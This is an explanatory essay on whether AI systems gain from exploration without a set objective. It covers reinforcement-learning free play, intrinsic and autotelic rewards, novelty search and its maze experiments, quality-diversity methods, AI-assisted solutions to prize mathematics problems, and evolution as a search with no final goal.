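# Whether AI systems benefit from exploration that serves no set objective

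## What exploration without an objective means

Exploration without an objective is activity through which an AI system gathers experience while nobody has given it a goal. For example, a robot arm switched on in an unfamiliar warehouse might have several minutes before its first order arrives. It can stand still until then, or it can swing about, open and close its gripper and nudge a nearby crate. *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* proposes training machines to use such minutes, and describes a robot that would "shake itself and wiggle around for a few minutes" and then be able to operate that exact arm. The essay reports no experiment, and its author knew of nobody who had tried the idea.

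Almost everything else in AI training uses an objective, which is a measure of success, such as a reward or a fitness score, that a search or training process is designed to raise. Undirected exploration is exploration that no outside goal directs, although a built-in signal or goals the system picks itself may still steer it. Some older work on machine learning uses the term more narrowly, to mean acting at random. It is hard to settle whether AI systems benefit from undirected exploration, partly because the phrase covers several different things.

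### How objectives train AI systems

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here the arm and the program that controls it) observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, such as one order from arrival to packing. Training adjusts the policy, written π, to raise the total reward it can expect, which Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes in the standard form:

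J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over possible episodes, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, so a long warm-up is worthwhile only if it raises later rewards enough to make up for the discount.

An agent that collects reward while it learns must trade off exploiting the best action it has found so far against exploring others that may turn out better or worse. The textbook example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each time the agent tries a new machine, it gives up a pull on the best one so far. A common but crude remedy is to usually take the best action found so far and occasionally take a random one.

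Evolutionary search works on a population of candidate designs instead of a single agent. A fitness function scores each candidate, the best ones reproduce with small random changes, and the cycle repeats. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that instead selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

A large language model usually goes through several training stages, each with its own objective. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate worked examples. Preference tuning pushes it towards answers that people, or models of people's judgements, rate higher. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards it when a program confirms the result, for instance that code runs correctly or a proof holds. This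 order can vary, and NVIDIA's *RLP* brings reinforcement learning forward into pretraining. *The Era of Exploration*, an essay on this kind of training, points out that a model trains on a finite set of prompts but must then handle whatever users send it, a gap that exploration might fill.

### Four things the phrase can mean

The arm's wiggling might be exploration shaped by later reward, exploration for an intrinsic reward, exploration by pursuing goals the arm sets itself, or activity with no score at all.

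*Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* proposes free exploration as a way to improve later reward. It would hold the reward at zero for the first stretch of every episode and then resume scoring as usual. Nothing a robot arm does in that stretch earns or loses reward directly, but training still passes credit backwards in time. If a certain shake of the wrist tends to come before accurate picking, it becomes slightly more likely in the next free-play period, while movements that don't help become less likely. After many simulated warehouses with differently built arms, the shake has become a diagnostic routine. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar arrangement in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. The agent gets a set number of free episodes, and if it still needs to explore after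 those run out, the extra exploration lowers its score.

A period in which an agent need not earn reward may help when exploring means giving up reward early on. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that in such cases the leading methods for maximising reward summed over a series of episodes can get stuck never exploring. Norman's remedy is to train two policies, one that only explores and one that only exploits. However, Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, produced exploratory behaviour by training an agent on task reward alone, with no free period and no exploration bonus. Their agent played a three-armed bandit whose odds stayed fixed for 30 episodes on average. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it reached 0.70, against 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. The effect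 depended on the same odds recurring across episodes and on the agent's memory. The score fell to 0.04 when the odds changed after every episode, and to about zero when the agent's memory was cut to 32 tokens.

These findings are compatible if what matters is how much reward an agent gives up by exploring. Trying a new slot machine yields no reward at worst, whereas Norman's hard cases require the agent to sacrifice reward early on. Also, in the bandit experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on recordings of random play, so the training data already contained a good deal of exploration that was not driven by reward.

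An intrinsic reward is a score computed from the agent's own experience, such as surprise or novelty, and not from success at a task. Under Belikov's strict test, the computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, not hidden facts about the environment. Suppose a robot arm earns a point whenever its gripper ends up somewhere it failed to predict. It will wiggle until it can predict where its movements take the gripper, and then it will have no incentive to continue. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that such a reward belongs to the agent's learning algorithm, but that the agent can optimise it like any other reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common method in which the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the intrinsic score and the task score.

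Agents that choose their own goals are called autotelic. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual loop. The agent samples a goal, tries to reach it, stores what happened, computes an internal reward for how well the result matches the goal, and updates both its policy and its way of choosing goals. It also relabels past attempts in hindsight with the goals they actually reached. If a robot arm reaches for the top shelf and hits the middle one, the agent can use that attempt as an example of how to reach the middle shelf.

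The last kind of exploration is movement that nothing scores. In *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2024), a simulated arm carries out randomly chosen actions, which roboticists call motor babbling after the early movements of infants. The system records the arm's joint positions and the position of its tip before and after each action. It uses these records to train a forward model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots* (2019) also starts with random movement, by a robot whose body plan the system does not know. The system uses the resulting data to train a model of that body, and only then uses a reward signal to learn a task by practising on the model.

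*Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) divides exploration methods along nearly the same lines, into unstructured exploration, intrinsic rewards and goal-based methods. It has no separate category for exploration that later reward shapes, which is easy to overlook because it would look the same on camera as the other kinds. The kinds differ in what would change the arm's wiggling. Retraining the arm for different orders would change a routine that later reward shaped. Making the arm perfectly predictable would remove the incentive for surprise-seeking wiggling. An autotelic arm moves on to another goal when its rule for choosing goals favours one, while random babbling continues through all of these changes.

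### Whether a signal for exploring is itself an objective

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) respond to the old objection that novelty search still has an objective, because the designer adds a signal that rewards exploring. They reply that objectives in their field have described where a search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular region. Novelty depends on what the search has already encountered, so it changes constantly, and it is largely unrelated to the experiment's actual goal. They add that calling every incentive an objective hides important differences.

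This reply shows that novelty steers exploration in a different way, not that nothing steers it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) themselves say in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty", and that the measure of novelty must suit the domain. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences between behaviours count. For the warehouse arm, a measure based on where the gripper ends up would encourage reaching into new places, while one based on motor noise would encourage rattling. A designer who picks the first measure is already using some idea of useful work to guide the exploration.

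Theoretical work on "reward-free" learning shows the same thing on a small scale. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent first explores an environment for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must work out a near-optimal policy for it from the data already collected. Although no task guides the first phase, the algorithm in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) directs the agent during that phase with an "exploration-driven reward function" that it constructs itself. The phase is "reward-free" only in the sense that the agent doesn't see the task's reward.

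A reward for exploring can also come from outside the agent without being tied to a task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call exploration "goal-free" when a language-model agent enters an environment with no assignment. They train this ability by rewarding exploration coverage. For each environment, they list the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should find, and the score is the fraction the agent discovers. Because the list contains facts the agent has not observed, the score is not an intrinsic reward by Belikov's test, but it doesn't depend on completing a task either. During training, the agent still has an external objective, which is to discover what is on the list. After training, it can explore a new environment without being scored.

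Exploration without an objective can mean exploration with no task goal, where no outside assignment directs the behaviour at the time. It can also mean exploration with no goal of any kind, which is a far stronger condition that an agent with an internal goal does not meet. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) classes hunger as internal but extrinsic, because hunger arises within the animal but sends it after food. A low-battery alarm that sends the warehouse robot to its charger is much like hunger in this respect.

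Recent experiments with language models come closer to the strong condition but don't fully meet it. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, argue that earlier curiosity and self-set-goal methods all keep an engineered signal that defines progress. They left AI coding agents in a simulated world with no task and no reward. The main runs included a file describing the agent as curious and easily bored, which gave some direction, if not a goal; five further runs omitted it. Training on objectives had also already shaped each agent's language model. Only random babbling clearly lacks a goal while it runs, and even then someone later trains a model on the data. The weaker condition, the absence of a task goal, is therefore the one worth testing in AI systems.

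### What would count as a benefit

Exploration can help an AI system in several ways, and one benefit can occur without the others. The most obvious is later task success, such as the arm packing more orders correctly after its free minutes. To isolate what exploration adds, Ye and colleagues give one fixed agent the notes from different explorers and compare how well it does the job with each set. Exploration can also widen an agent's range of behaviour, which researchers can measure by counting the distinct things it does or by its exploration coverage. An arm may score highly on both measures while packing no better than before.

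Internal representation, which covers how the system encodes what it has encountered and whether it can reuse the parts, is harder to observe. For the arm, one test is how accurately its forward model predicts movements it has never made. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Ye and colleagues test it by moving objects, changing the conditions under which actions work, and adding distractors.

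These measures mean little without a comparison, and the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. An agent that has explored will often beat one that has never seen the environment, which shows that experience is useful. A harder test is to compare it with an agent that has spent the same amount of time practising the tasks themselves. Cloos and colleagues' main comparison is the easier one, between agents with thirty hours in the simulated world and otherwise identical agents with none.

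Results from Ye and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways, each for up to 300 steps, and tested it in three text-based environments covering household chores, science experiments and crafting.

| Training | Average task success, with no exploration phase before the test |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% |
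| Tasks and exploration, five to one | 77.2% |

Exploration alone doubled the success rate compared with no training, but that rate was still 25 points lower than with task practice. Mixing the two gave the highest rate, by a modest margin, even though only part of the training was on tasks.

Task practice is also becoming more effective, because AI agents have become good at it. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports a robot agent that keeps code and notes from its practice attempts. Practice raised its success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%. The second figure somewhat overstates the typical result, since the researchers ran practice five times per task and evaluated the most successful run. Still, any argument that a robot should spend its spare time exploring without an objective has to account for the gains of about that size it could get from practice.

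### A formal definition of open-ended learning

Some advocates of exploration without an objective hope it will lead to learning that never stops, rather than to a single benefit. A process is called open-ended if it can keep producing new and meaningful things. Earlier formal definitions require that what an agent produces remain both novel and learnable to an observer. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could meet this requirement forever without getting better at anything.

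Their alternative rests on a quantity they call the bit-equivalent: the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose actions worth a given expected reward. In symbols,

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward of A is at least ρ

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the chosen action, and I(θ; A), the mutual information, measures how closely the choice tracks those facts. Imagine four warehouse gates, one of them open, with a reward of 1 for choosing it. A blind guess earns 0.25 on average and needs no information. Earning 1 every time takes two bits, enough to single out one gate in four. An environment is open-ended, on this definition, if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing at least in proportion to time.

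Most classic bandit problems do not meet the condition. With eight slot machines, three bits are enough to identify any machine, so the quantity stays bounded however long the agent plays. Having infinitely many machines with independent odds does not help much, because the agent can only identify machines it has tried, and the information needed to do so grows with the logarithm of time.

Zhu and Van Roy then build an open-ended environment, the "insatiable" bandit. It has an endless row of switches, and each action turns on a finite set of them. Each switch that is on adds a hidden amount to the reward, drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about one in six is worth turning on. There is always another good switch to find, and finding it always takes more information. Ordinary Thompson sampling fails here because it tries to act on the whole endless row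 at once. An agent confined to a fixed number of switches stops improving, but increasing the number it considers as it learns solves the problem. A variant whose reward is always 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so the rewards need not grow without limit.

This definition judges open-ended learning by reward, so an arm that kept inventing new gestures forever would not count as an open-ended learner unless the gestures kept raising its reward. The theory also covers only bandits, where an action never changes the situation for the next one, whereas a real arm changes its situation when it knocks over a crate. The successful agent also needs its designer to set how fast its window widens.

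## Searching for novelty instead of the goal

Novelty search, which rewards candidates only for behaving unlike earlier ones, sometimes reaches a goal sooner than a search that aims at it. Lehman and Stanley showed this in 2011 with simulated robots, and later argued that the lesson applies to science, education and most other ambitious pursuits. The robot results are striking but depend heavily on the kind of maze the robots navigate. The 2026 results in mathematics are a challenge to the wider argument, because AI systems aimed directly at famous open problems and solved several of them.

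### Why aiming at a goal can fail

In search, an objective is deceptive when improving on it leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley's example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together. A search that scored each attempt by how far apart the fingers were would reward pulling and discard the necessary push.

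That inward push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, whether or not it resembles it. Lehman and Stanley's argument has four steps:

1. The more ambitious a goal is, the more likely it is that the obvious measure of progress is deceptive.
2. The stepping stones to such a goal score badly, so a search that keeps only high scorers throws them away.
3. A search that rewards difference can keep them, because progress towards the goal plays no part in selection.
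4. Ignoring the goal can therefore be the faster way to reach it.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a physical task limits what a robot can do, even when the number of possible controllers is unlimited, so a search for novelty does not face endless ways to be different. Thousands of different neural networks might all drive a robot into the same corner, and a search that compares only where robots end up treats them as one behaviour. Their experiments also use NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and adds connections over the generations, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the search has found the ways a two-legged robot can fall over, a robot has to stay upright for a step to do something new.

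### How the algorithm works

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a set of numbers that sums up what a candidate did. For a maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it ended its run. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds earlier behaviours that were novel when they appeared.
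3. Score the candidate by sparseness, its average distance from the k most similar behaviours.
4. Add the behaviour to the archive if the score exceeds a threshold.
5. Breed from the highest scorers, with small random changes.
6. Check whether any candidate has reached the goal, and stop if one has.

In symbols, the sparseness of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x and the sum runs over the k nearest.

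Suppose k is 2, four earlier robots ended at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (6, 2) on the maze floor, and the goal is at (2, 4), behind a wall. Robot A now ends at (2, 2) and robot B at (6, 5). For simplicity, this example compares each of them only with the four earlier robots. It uses squared distances, as Lehman and Stanley did. A's two nearest neighbours are both at a squared distance of 1, so its sparseness is 1. B's are at 9 and 32, so its sparseness is 20.5. A finished 2 units from the goal and B about 4.1, so a goal-driven search would breed from A, while novelty search would breed from B.

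With a threshold of 3, B also enters the archive and A does not. A later robot that ends at (6, 6) scores 8.5 with B in the archive, but would have scored 28.5 without it. The reward for visiting a region shrinks as robots visit it, which pushes the search towards less-visited regions.

### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley's maze robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the rough direction of the goal. A neural network evolved by NEAT turned these readings into steering and speed. The goal-driven version scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished, and the novelty version scored it by sparseness. All other settings were the same. A third version, the control, assigned scores at random. Each run allowed up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze.

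In the medium maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs. Novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations, and goal-driven search took 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 of 40 runs, so the maze was not especially hard.

The hard maze has a dead end close to the goal, and the route that reaches the goal first leads well away from it. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, goal-driven search in 3 and random selection in 4. Selecting robots by their distance to the goal thus worked no better than selecting them at random. When Lehman and Stanley plotted where the robots finished, the goal-driven ones were clustered in the dead ends, while those from novelty search were spread across the whole maze.

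Comparing every robot with a growing archive of behaviours takes more and more computing. A simple fix was to cap the archive at 250 behaviours and overwrite the oldest. With this cap, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.

The walking task used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could. Its network's only two inputs showed whether each foot was touching the ground. Here the behaviour description was the robot's position at each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for goal-driven search. The best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with goal-driven search.

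Deception probably explains part of this gap. A robot that lunges forward and falls travels farther than one that starts to swing its legs and topples on the spot, although leg-swinging is closer to walking. More than 40% of goal-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. The average gain of 40% is modest compared with the result in the hard maze, and novelty search's distances varied more from run to run.

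### Open spaces and harder mazes

Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search had solved the enclosed maze almost every time, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-driven search solved the open maze in 2, and the difference was not statistically significant. Outside the maze, a robot can end somewhere new just by leaving at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search's success therefore depended on walls that left robots few ways to reach new places without navigating well.

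This result matters as much as the famous one, but accounts of novelty search often leave it out. For example, Zare (2026) writes in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* that novelty search "consistently outperformed" goal-driven search in deceptive mazes.

The advantage persists in enclosed mazes as the route gets longer. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) built two harder mazes and added a third method, surprise search. It groups the robots' end positions into clusters and predicts where robots will end next by extending each cluster's movement over the last two generations in a straight line. It then rewards robots for ending somewhere else. Unlike novelty search, it can reward a return to a place that robots visited long ago. The table compares these results with those from 2011.

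| Maze | Runs of each method | Solved by goal-driven search | Solved by novelty search | Solved by surprise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (2011) | 40 | 3 | 39 | not tested |
| Hard, two outer walls removed (2011) | 100 | 2 | 5 | not tested |
| Very hard (2017) | 100 | 0 | 85 | 99 |
| Extremely hard (2017) | 100 | 0 | 48 | 67 |

People designed all of these mazes to be deceptive, however. To test more ordinary mazes, Gravina and colleagues had a program generate 60 by repeatedly dividing a square with walls and leaving a gap in each wall. They ran each method 50 times in every maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than goal-driven search in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%, and the two tied in the rest. It needed about 76,000 evaluations on average, compared with 84,000 for goal-driven search and 72,000 for surprise search. Its advantage of about 10% over goal-driven search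 is much smaller than the earlier result of 39 runs against 3.

### Testing the argument

The claim that ambitious goals are usually deceptive is less informative than it sounds. Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time. On that definition, the claim means little more than that ambitious goals are hard to reach. It is more informative if deception means that the score leads away from the solution, but then it is not always true. In the generated mazes, novelty search and goal-driven search tended to struggle in the same places, which suggests that a misleading score was not the only source of difficulty.

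A better measure of progress can also remove the problem. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, placed waypoints along the correct route through the 2011 mazes and rewarded robots for each one they passed. In the hard maze, goal-driven search then needed 26,954 evaluations on average, against 33,320 for novelty search. In the medium maze the two were about equal. Straight-line distance had been a bad measure of progress, but having a goal did no harm once the measure was good. However, placing the waypoints required knowing the route, and there may be nobody who knows the route to an invention that hasn't been made yet.

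Novelty search also maximises a score. Lehman and Stanley point out that this score favours no particular region, but novelty search still has a problem very like deception. In the open maze, a robot could earn a high novelty score by driving off into empty space, which did not help find the goal. Novelty search avoids the deception that comes from measuring distance to a goal, but it can waste effort wherever new behaviour is easy to produce but useless.

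Designers are most likely to reintroduce the goal indirectly through the behaviour description. Reaching the exit of a maze means ending at a particular position, so a search that tries to fill the floor with end positions will eventually include the exit. The link is even closer in the walking task. Most early robots fall near the start, so one that walks several metres looks very different from the rest. Novelty search did not reward distance directly, but its designers had chosen a description in which walking far was a good way to be novel.

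Lehman and Stanley tested how much the description of a robot's behavior matters. Recording a robot's position 200 times during its run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference. When they divided the hard maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots ending in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still worked. Novelty search did poorly when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, two robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal.

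So the designer needs to know which differences matter, though not the route. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) regard this as a serious weakness, because the results of novelty search then depend on the designer's beliefs. They discuss a more general description, which compares the actions that agents would take in a fixed sample of situations, but they acknowledge that somebody still has to choose the situations. The choice is easy in a maze and much harder in a field such as drug design, where it may be unclear which differences between candidates are worth exploring.

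Novelty search also needs a way to recognise a valuable result. In the mazes this is easy, because a program checks whether each robot has finished within five units of the goal. This check determines when the search has succeeded but does not guide it. Without it, novelty search would keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places, and nothing would distinguish the one that reached the goal.

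People can do some of this recognising during the search. In Woolley and Stanley's main experiment, six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms looked at groups of robots and picked the promising ones. They could then ask for ordinary offspring, a short novelty search starting from their picks, or goal-driven refinement. In the hard maze they reached a solution after 7,481 evaluations on average, less than a quarter of what novelty search needed alone, and made only about 32 choices per run. They chose novelty search 59% of the time and goal-driven refinement 12%.

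The participants in Woolley and Stanley's experiment knew that their task was to solve the maze, and they could see all of it. Although Woolley and Stanley present this as a search with no explicit objective, the participants' judgement worked as a more flexible objective, because they could credit a robot for almost turning a corner. The experiment is good evidence for combining novelty with informed judgement, but weaker evidence for doing without a goal. In *Review Essay*, a 2026 blog post, kingcnut describes a newer approach called OMNI, which uses a language model to judge what is interesting. The model was trained on human writing, so its judgements still come indirectly from people.

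### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods bring the objective back, but use it only to choose between similar candidates. Gravina and colleagues describe the aim of these methods as a population that is as varied as possible and in which every member performs well. The best-known example, MAP-Elites, divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps one candidate, the elite, in each cell. The search picks an elite at random, changes it slightly, runs the result and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The new candidate takes that cell if it is empty or if the new candidate scores better than the current elite.

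In a maze, the cells could be squares of floor and the score could be how quickly a robot got there. A robot that ends in a far corner then competes only with others that end in that corner, so a robot in the dead end beside the goal cannot displace it. The search keeps the far corner as a stepping stone and still finds faster ways to reach it. A related method, novelty search with local competition, has no fixed cells. It rewards a candidate both for being novel and for outscoring the candidates most similar to it.

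Lehman and Stanley admit that novelty search has no particular mechanism for improving a rough solution once it has found one. They suggest using novelty to find an approximate answer and an objective to refine it. They also cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of their maze experiment, which used a different evolutionary algorithm. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the goal score found more exact ones.

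Woolley and Stanley warn that bringing back a deceptive score can eliminate stepping stones again. Using the score to compare only similar candidates reduces that risk, because a robot in the far corner never competes with one near the exit.

Quality-diversity methods still need a good behaviour description. In MAP-Elites, the designer chooses what the cells measure and where the grid stops. A grid covering only the maze would exclude the empty space outside the open version, but the designer would then be setting the boundary that the missing walls would have provided. Fine grids also become impractical when behaviour is described by many measurements. With ten divisions per measurement, two measurements give 100 cells and six give a million.

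### From robots to human achievement

Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book for general readers, extended the argument to research funding, education and innovation. In *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, the mathematician Hersh (2015) quotes the book's boldest claim, that "the greatest achievements become less likely when they are made objectives". Apart from the robots, the book draws on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, and on the history of technology. In one typical example, engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals, and decades later the ENIAC computer needed more than 18,000 of them. Someone trying to build a computer in 1900 would have had little reason to work on radio receivers.

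The history of vacuum tubes shows that a crucial component can come from an unrelated field, but not how often this happens or how often direct pursuit succeeds. The people who developed the tubes also had an objective. They were trying to improve radio receivers, and their work became a stepping stone to a goal that other people had later. Many inventions could have this history even if almost everyone involved was pursuing a definite goal.

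Hersh welcomed the book as experimental support for letting scientists follow their interests. In a review also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the evolutionary biologist de Vladar thought the book largely right but found its ideas one-sided and its leap from toy models to big social issues exaggerated. De Vladar added that the thesis is hard to argue against, because every achievement has stepping stones of some kind. A defender can use the thesis to explain why a planned project failed, and can say of one that succeeded that its goal was not really ambitious.

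The book limits its claim. In the passage Hersh quotes, it accepts objectives that are "sufficiently modest", and Hersh reports that its advice on research funding concerns goals not yet "within sight". Matuschak, in notes titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, similarly takes the thesis to apply when a goal is more than one stepping stone away.

The moon landing is a good test of this exemption because it was both planned and spectacular. kingcnut argues that by the 1960s many of the remaining steps could be broken down into engineering problems, which was not possible in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. If so, a goal that is deceptive in one century can be suitable for planning in the next. That is plausible, but the thesis is then useful only if people can tell in advance which kind of goal they have.

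### Named problems in mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question, open for about 90 years, was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. Smithsonian Magazine lists two other such successes from the same year. One was on a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In the other, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a model from Anthropic to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map can be reversed.

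People chose and named these goals in advance, and at least the Navier–Stokes problem was ambitious by any ordinary standard. These cases are therefore strong evidence against the general claim that making a great achievement an objective makes it less likely, though the goals may be of the kind that the book exempts.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search that began after the company heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. About 100 agents then solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, the version of Navier–Stokes for a fluid without viscosity. In response, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize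 problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later collected the most useful ideas and shared them between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

The search had a fixed goal but allowed a good deal of variety in how to reach it, which makes it closer to quality diversity than to pure goal-driven search. OpenAI was also flexible about which goal to pursue, and chose Navier–Stokes when an unexpected success made it look promising. But unlike the vacuum tube, the Euler problem was a stepping stone that closely resembled the final goal, and people could identify it as useful before anybody had solved it.

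Much of the groundwork already existed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the proof to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to build a breakdown out of an infinite series of layers, each harmless alone. By 2023 they had used it to prove that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under an irregular outside force. The remaining step was to make the method work with a smooth force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who announced AI-assisted results on closely related problems 12 hours before OpenAI, also relied heavily on this work. Two teams got past the same obstacle within weeks, which suggests the goal was close by then, although OpenAI had started only after hearing the rumour about the other team.

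This case gives the book's defenders some support. Most specialists were using computer-assisted methods, and the key idea came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had taken an unfashionable approach. A funding body that backed only the dominant approach might have missed it. However, their aim was conventional. They were studying how fluid equations break down, which is the subject of the prize problem, and Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to solve it themselves. Their history supports funding a variety of approaches to a goal much more than it supports having no goal.

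Mathematical proofs also have the unusual advantage that a computer can check them. OpenAI's agents produced a version of their proof for Lean, a program that verifies each logical step and can therefore identify the valuable find. This also avoids one source of deception. A complete proof either passes or fails, so there is no score for near misses that could lead the search into a dead end. But it also means that the final check gives little guidance along the way. The guidance had to come from elsewhere, including what the model had already learned, the Euler solution and the earlier human work. Mathematicians had already supplied many of the intermediate steps, which correspond to the waypoints in Woolley and Stanley's experiment.

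The Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 therefore does look like an exempt case, even setting aside that the attempt succeeded. A correct answer could be checked, and published work had narrowed the remaining difficulty to a specific obstacle. The problem would have been a worse target ten years earlier. Córdoba recalls that nobody then believed the equations could break down, so many people working on the problem directly would have been trying to prove something false.

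But if a problem open for 90 years counts as "within sight", the exemption covers far more than modest goals. It may cover much of mathematics, and any other field with reliable checks and a long record of partial results. The thesis is more plausible where nobody can write down a test for success or name a useful next step. Even there, the mathematical results cannot show which way of searching is better, because OpenAI had no comparison group of agents told simply to look for interesting mathematics with the same computing power and 88 hours.

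## Evolution and Picbreeder as searches with no final goal

Evolution produced human beings without ever aiming at intelligence, which proves that a process with no final target can produce intelligence at least once. People who favour undirected exploration often take this as evidence that search without a goal is powerful. It is much weaker evidence about how often such a search produces intelligence, what resources it takes, or whether aiming at a target would work better. Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking the ones that interested them, is a far smaller search with no final goal, and its records are detailed enough for researchers to analyse the results closely.

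### How evolution proceeds without a target

In natural selection, individuals differ, they pass on some of their differences, and some leave more offspring than others. A variant spreads if it outbreeds its rivals in a particular place and time. Selection does not favor a mutation that would help only distant descendants.

Natural selection exerts constant pressure that tends to raise reproductive success, so evolution does have an objective in one sense. But this objective has no fixed endpoint, and it doesn't specify traits such as eyes, wings or intelligence. The traits that help an organism reproduce change with the climate, the food supply and the other organisms nearby.

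Some mutations spread by luck rather than natural selection. Biologists call this genetic drift. In a population of N bacteria, a new mutation that makes no difference to survival has a 1 in N chance of eventually spreading to every member. Drift is stronger in small populations, and it can change a population until mutations that used to be useless become useful.

Traits can also acquire new uses. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word exaptation for a trait that now does something other than what it evolved for. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm or helped them attract mates before any dinosaur flew. Exaptations are stepping stones that selection first kept for reasons unrelated to their later use.

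A long experiment with bacteria shows this. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Every day, his team moved one per cent of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose and much more citrate. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, so the citrate went unused. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on it.

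Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) then restarted evolution from frozen samples. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability more readily, so some earlier change must have made this more likely. Quandt and colleagues (2015) identified one such change, a mutation affecting the enzyme citrate synthase. Selection had favoured it because it helped the bacteria grow on acetate, not citrate, but it later helped the first, weak citrate users survive.

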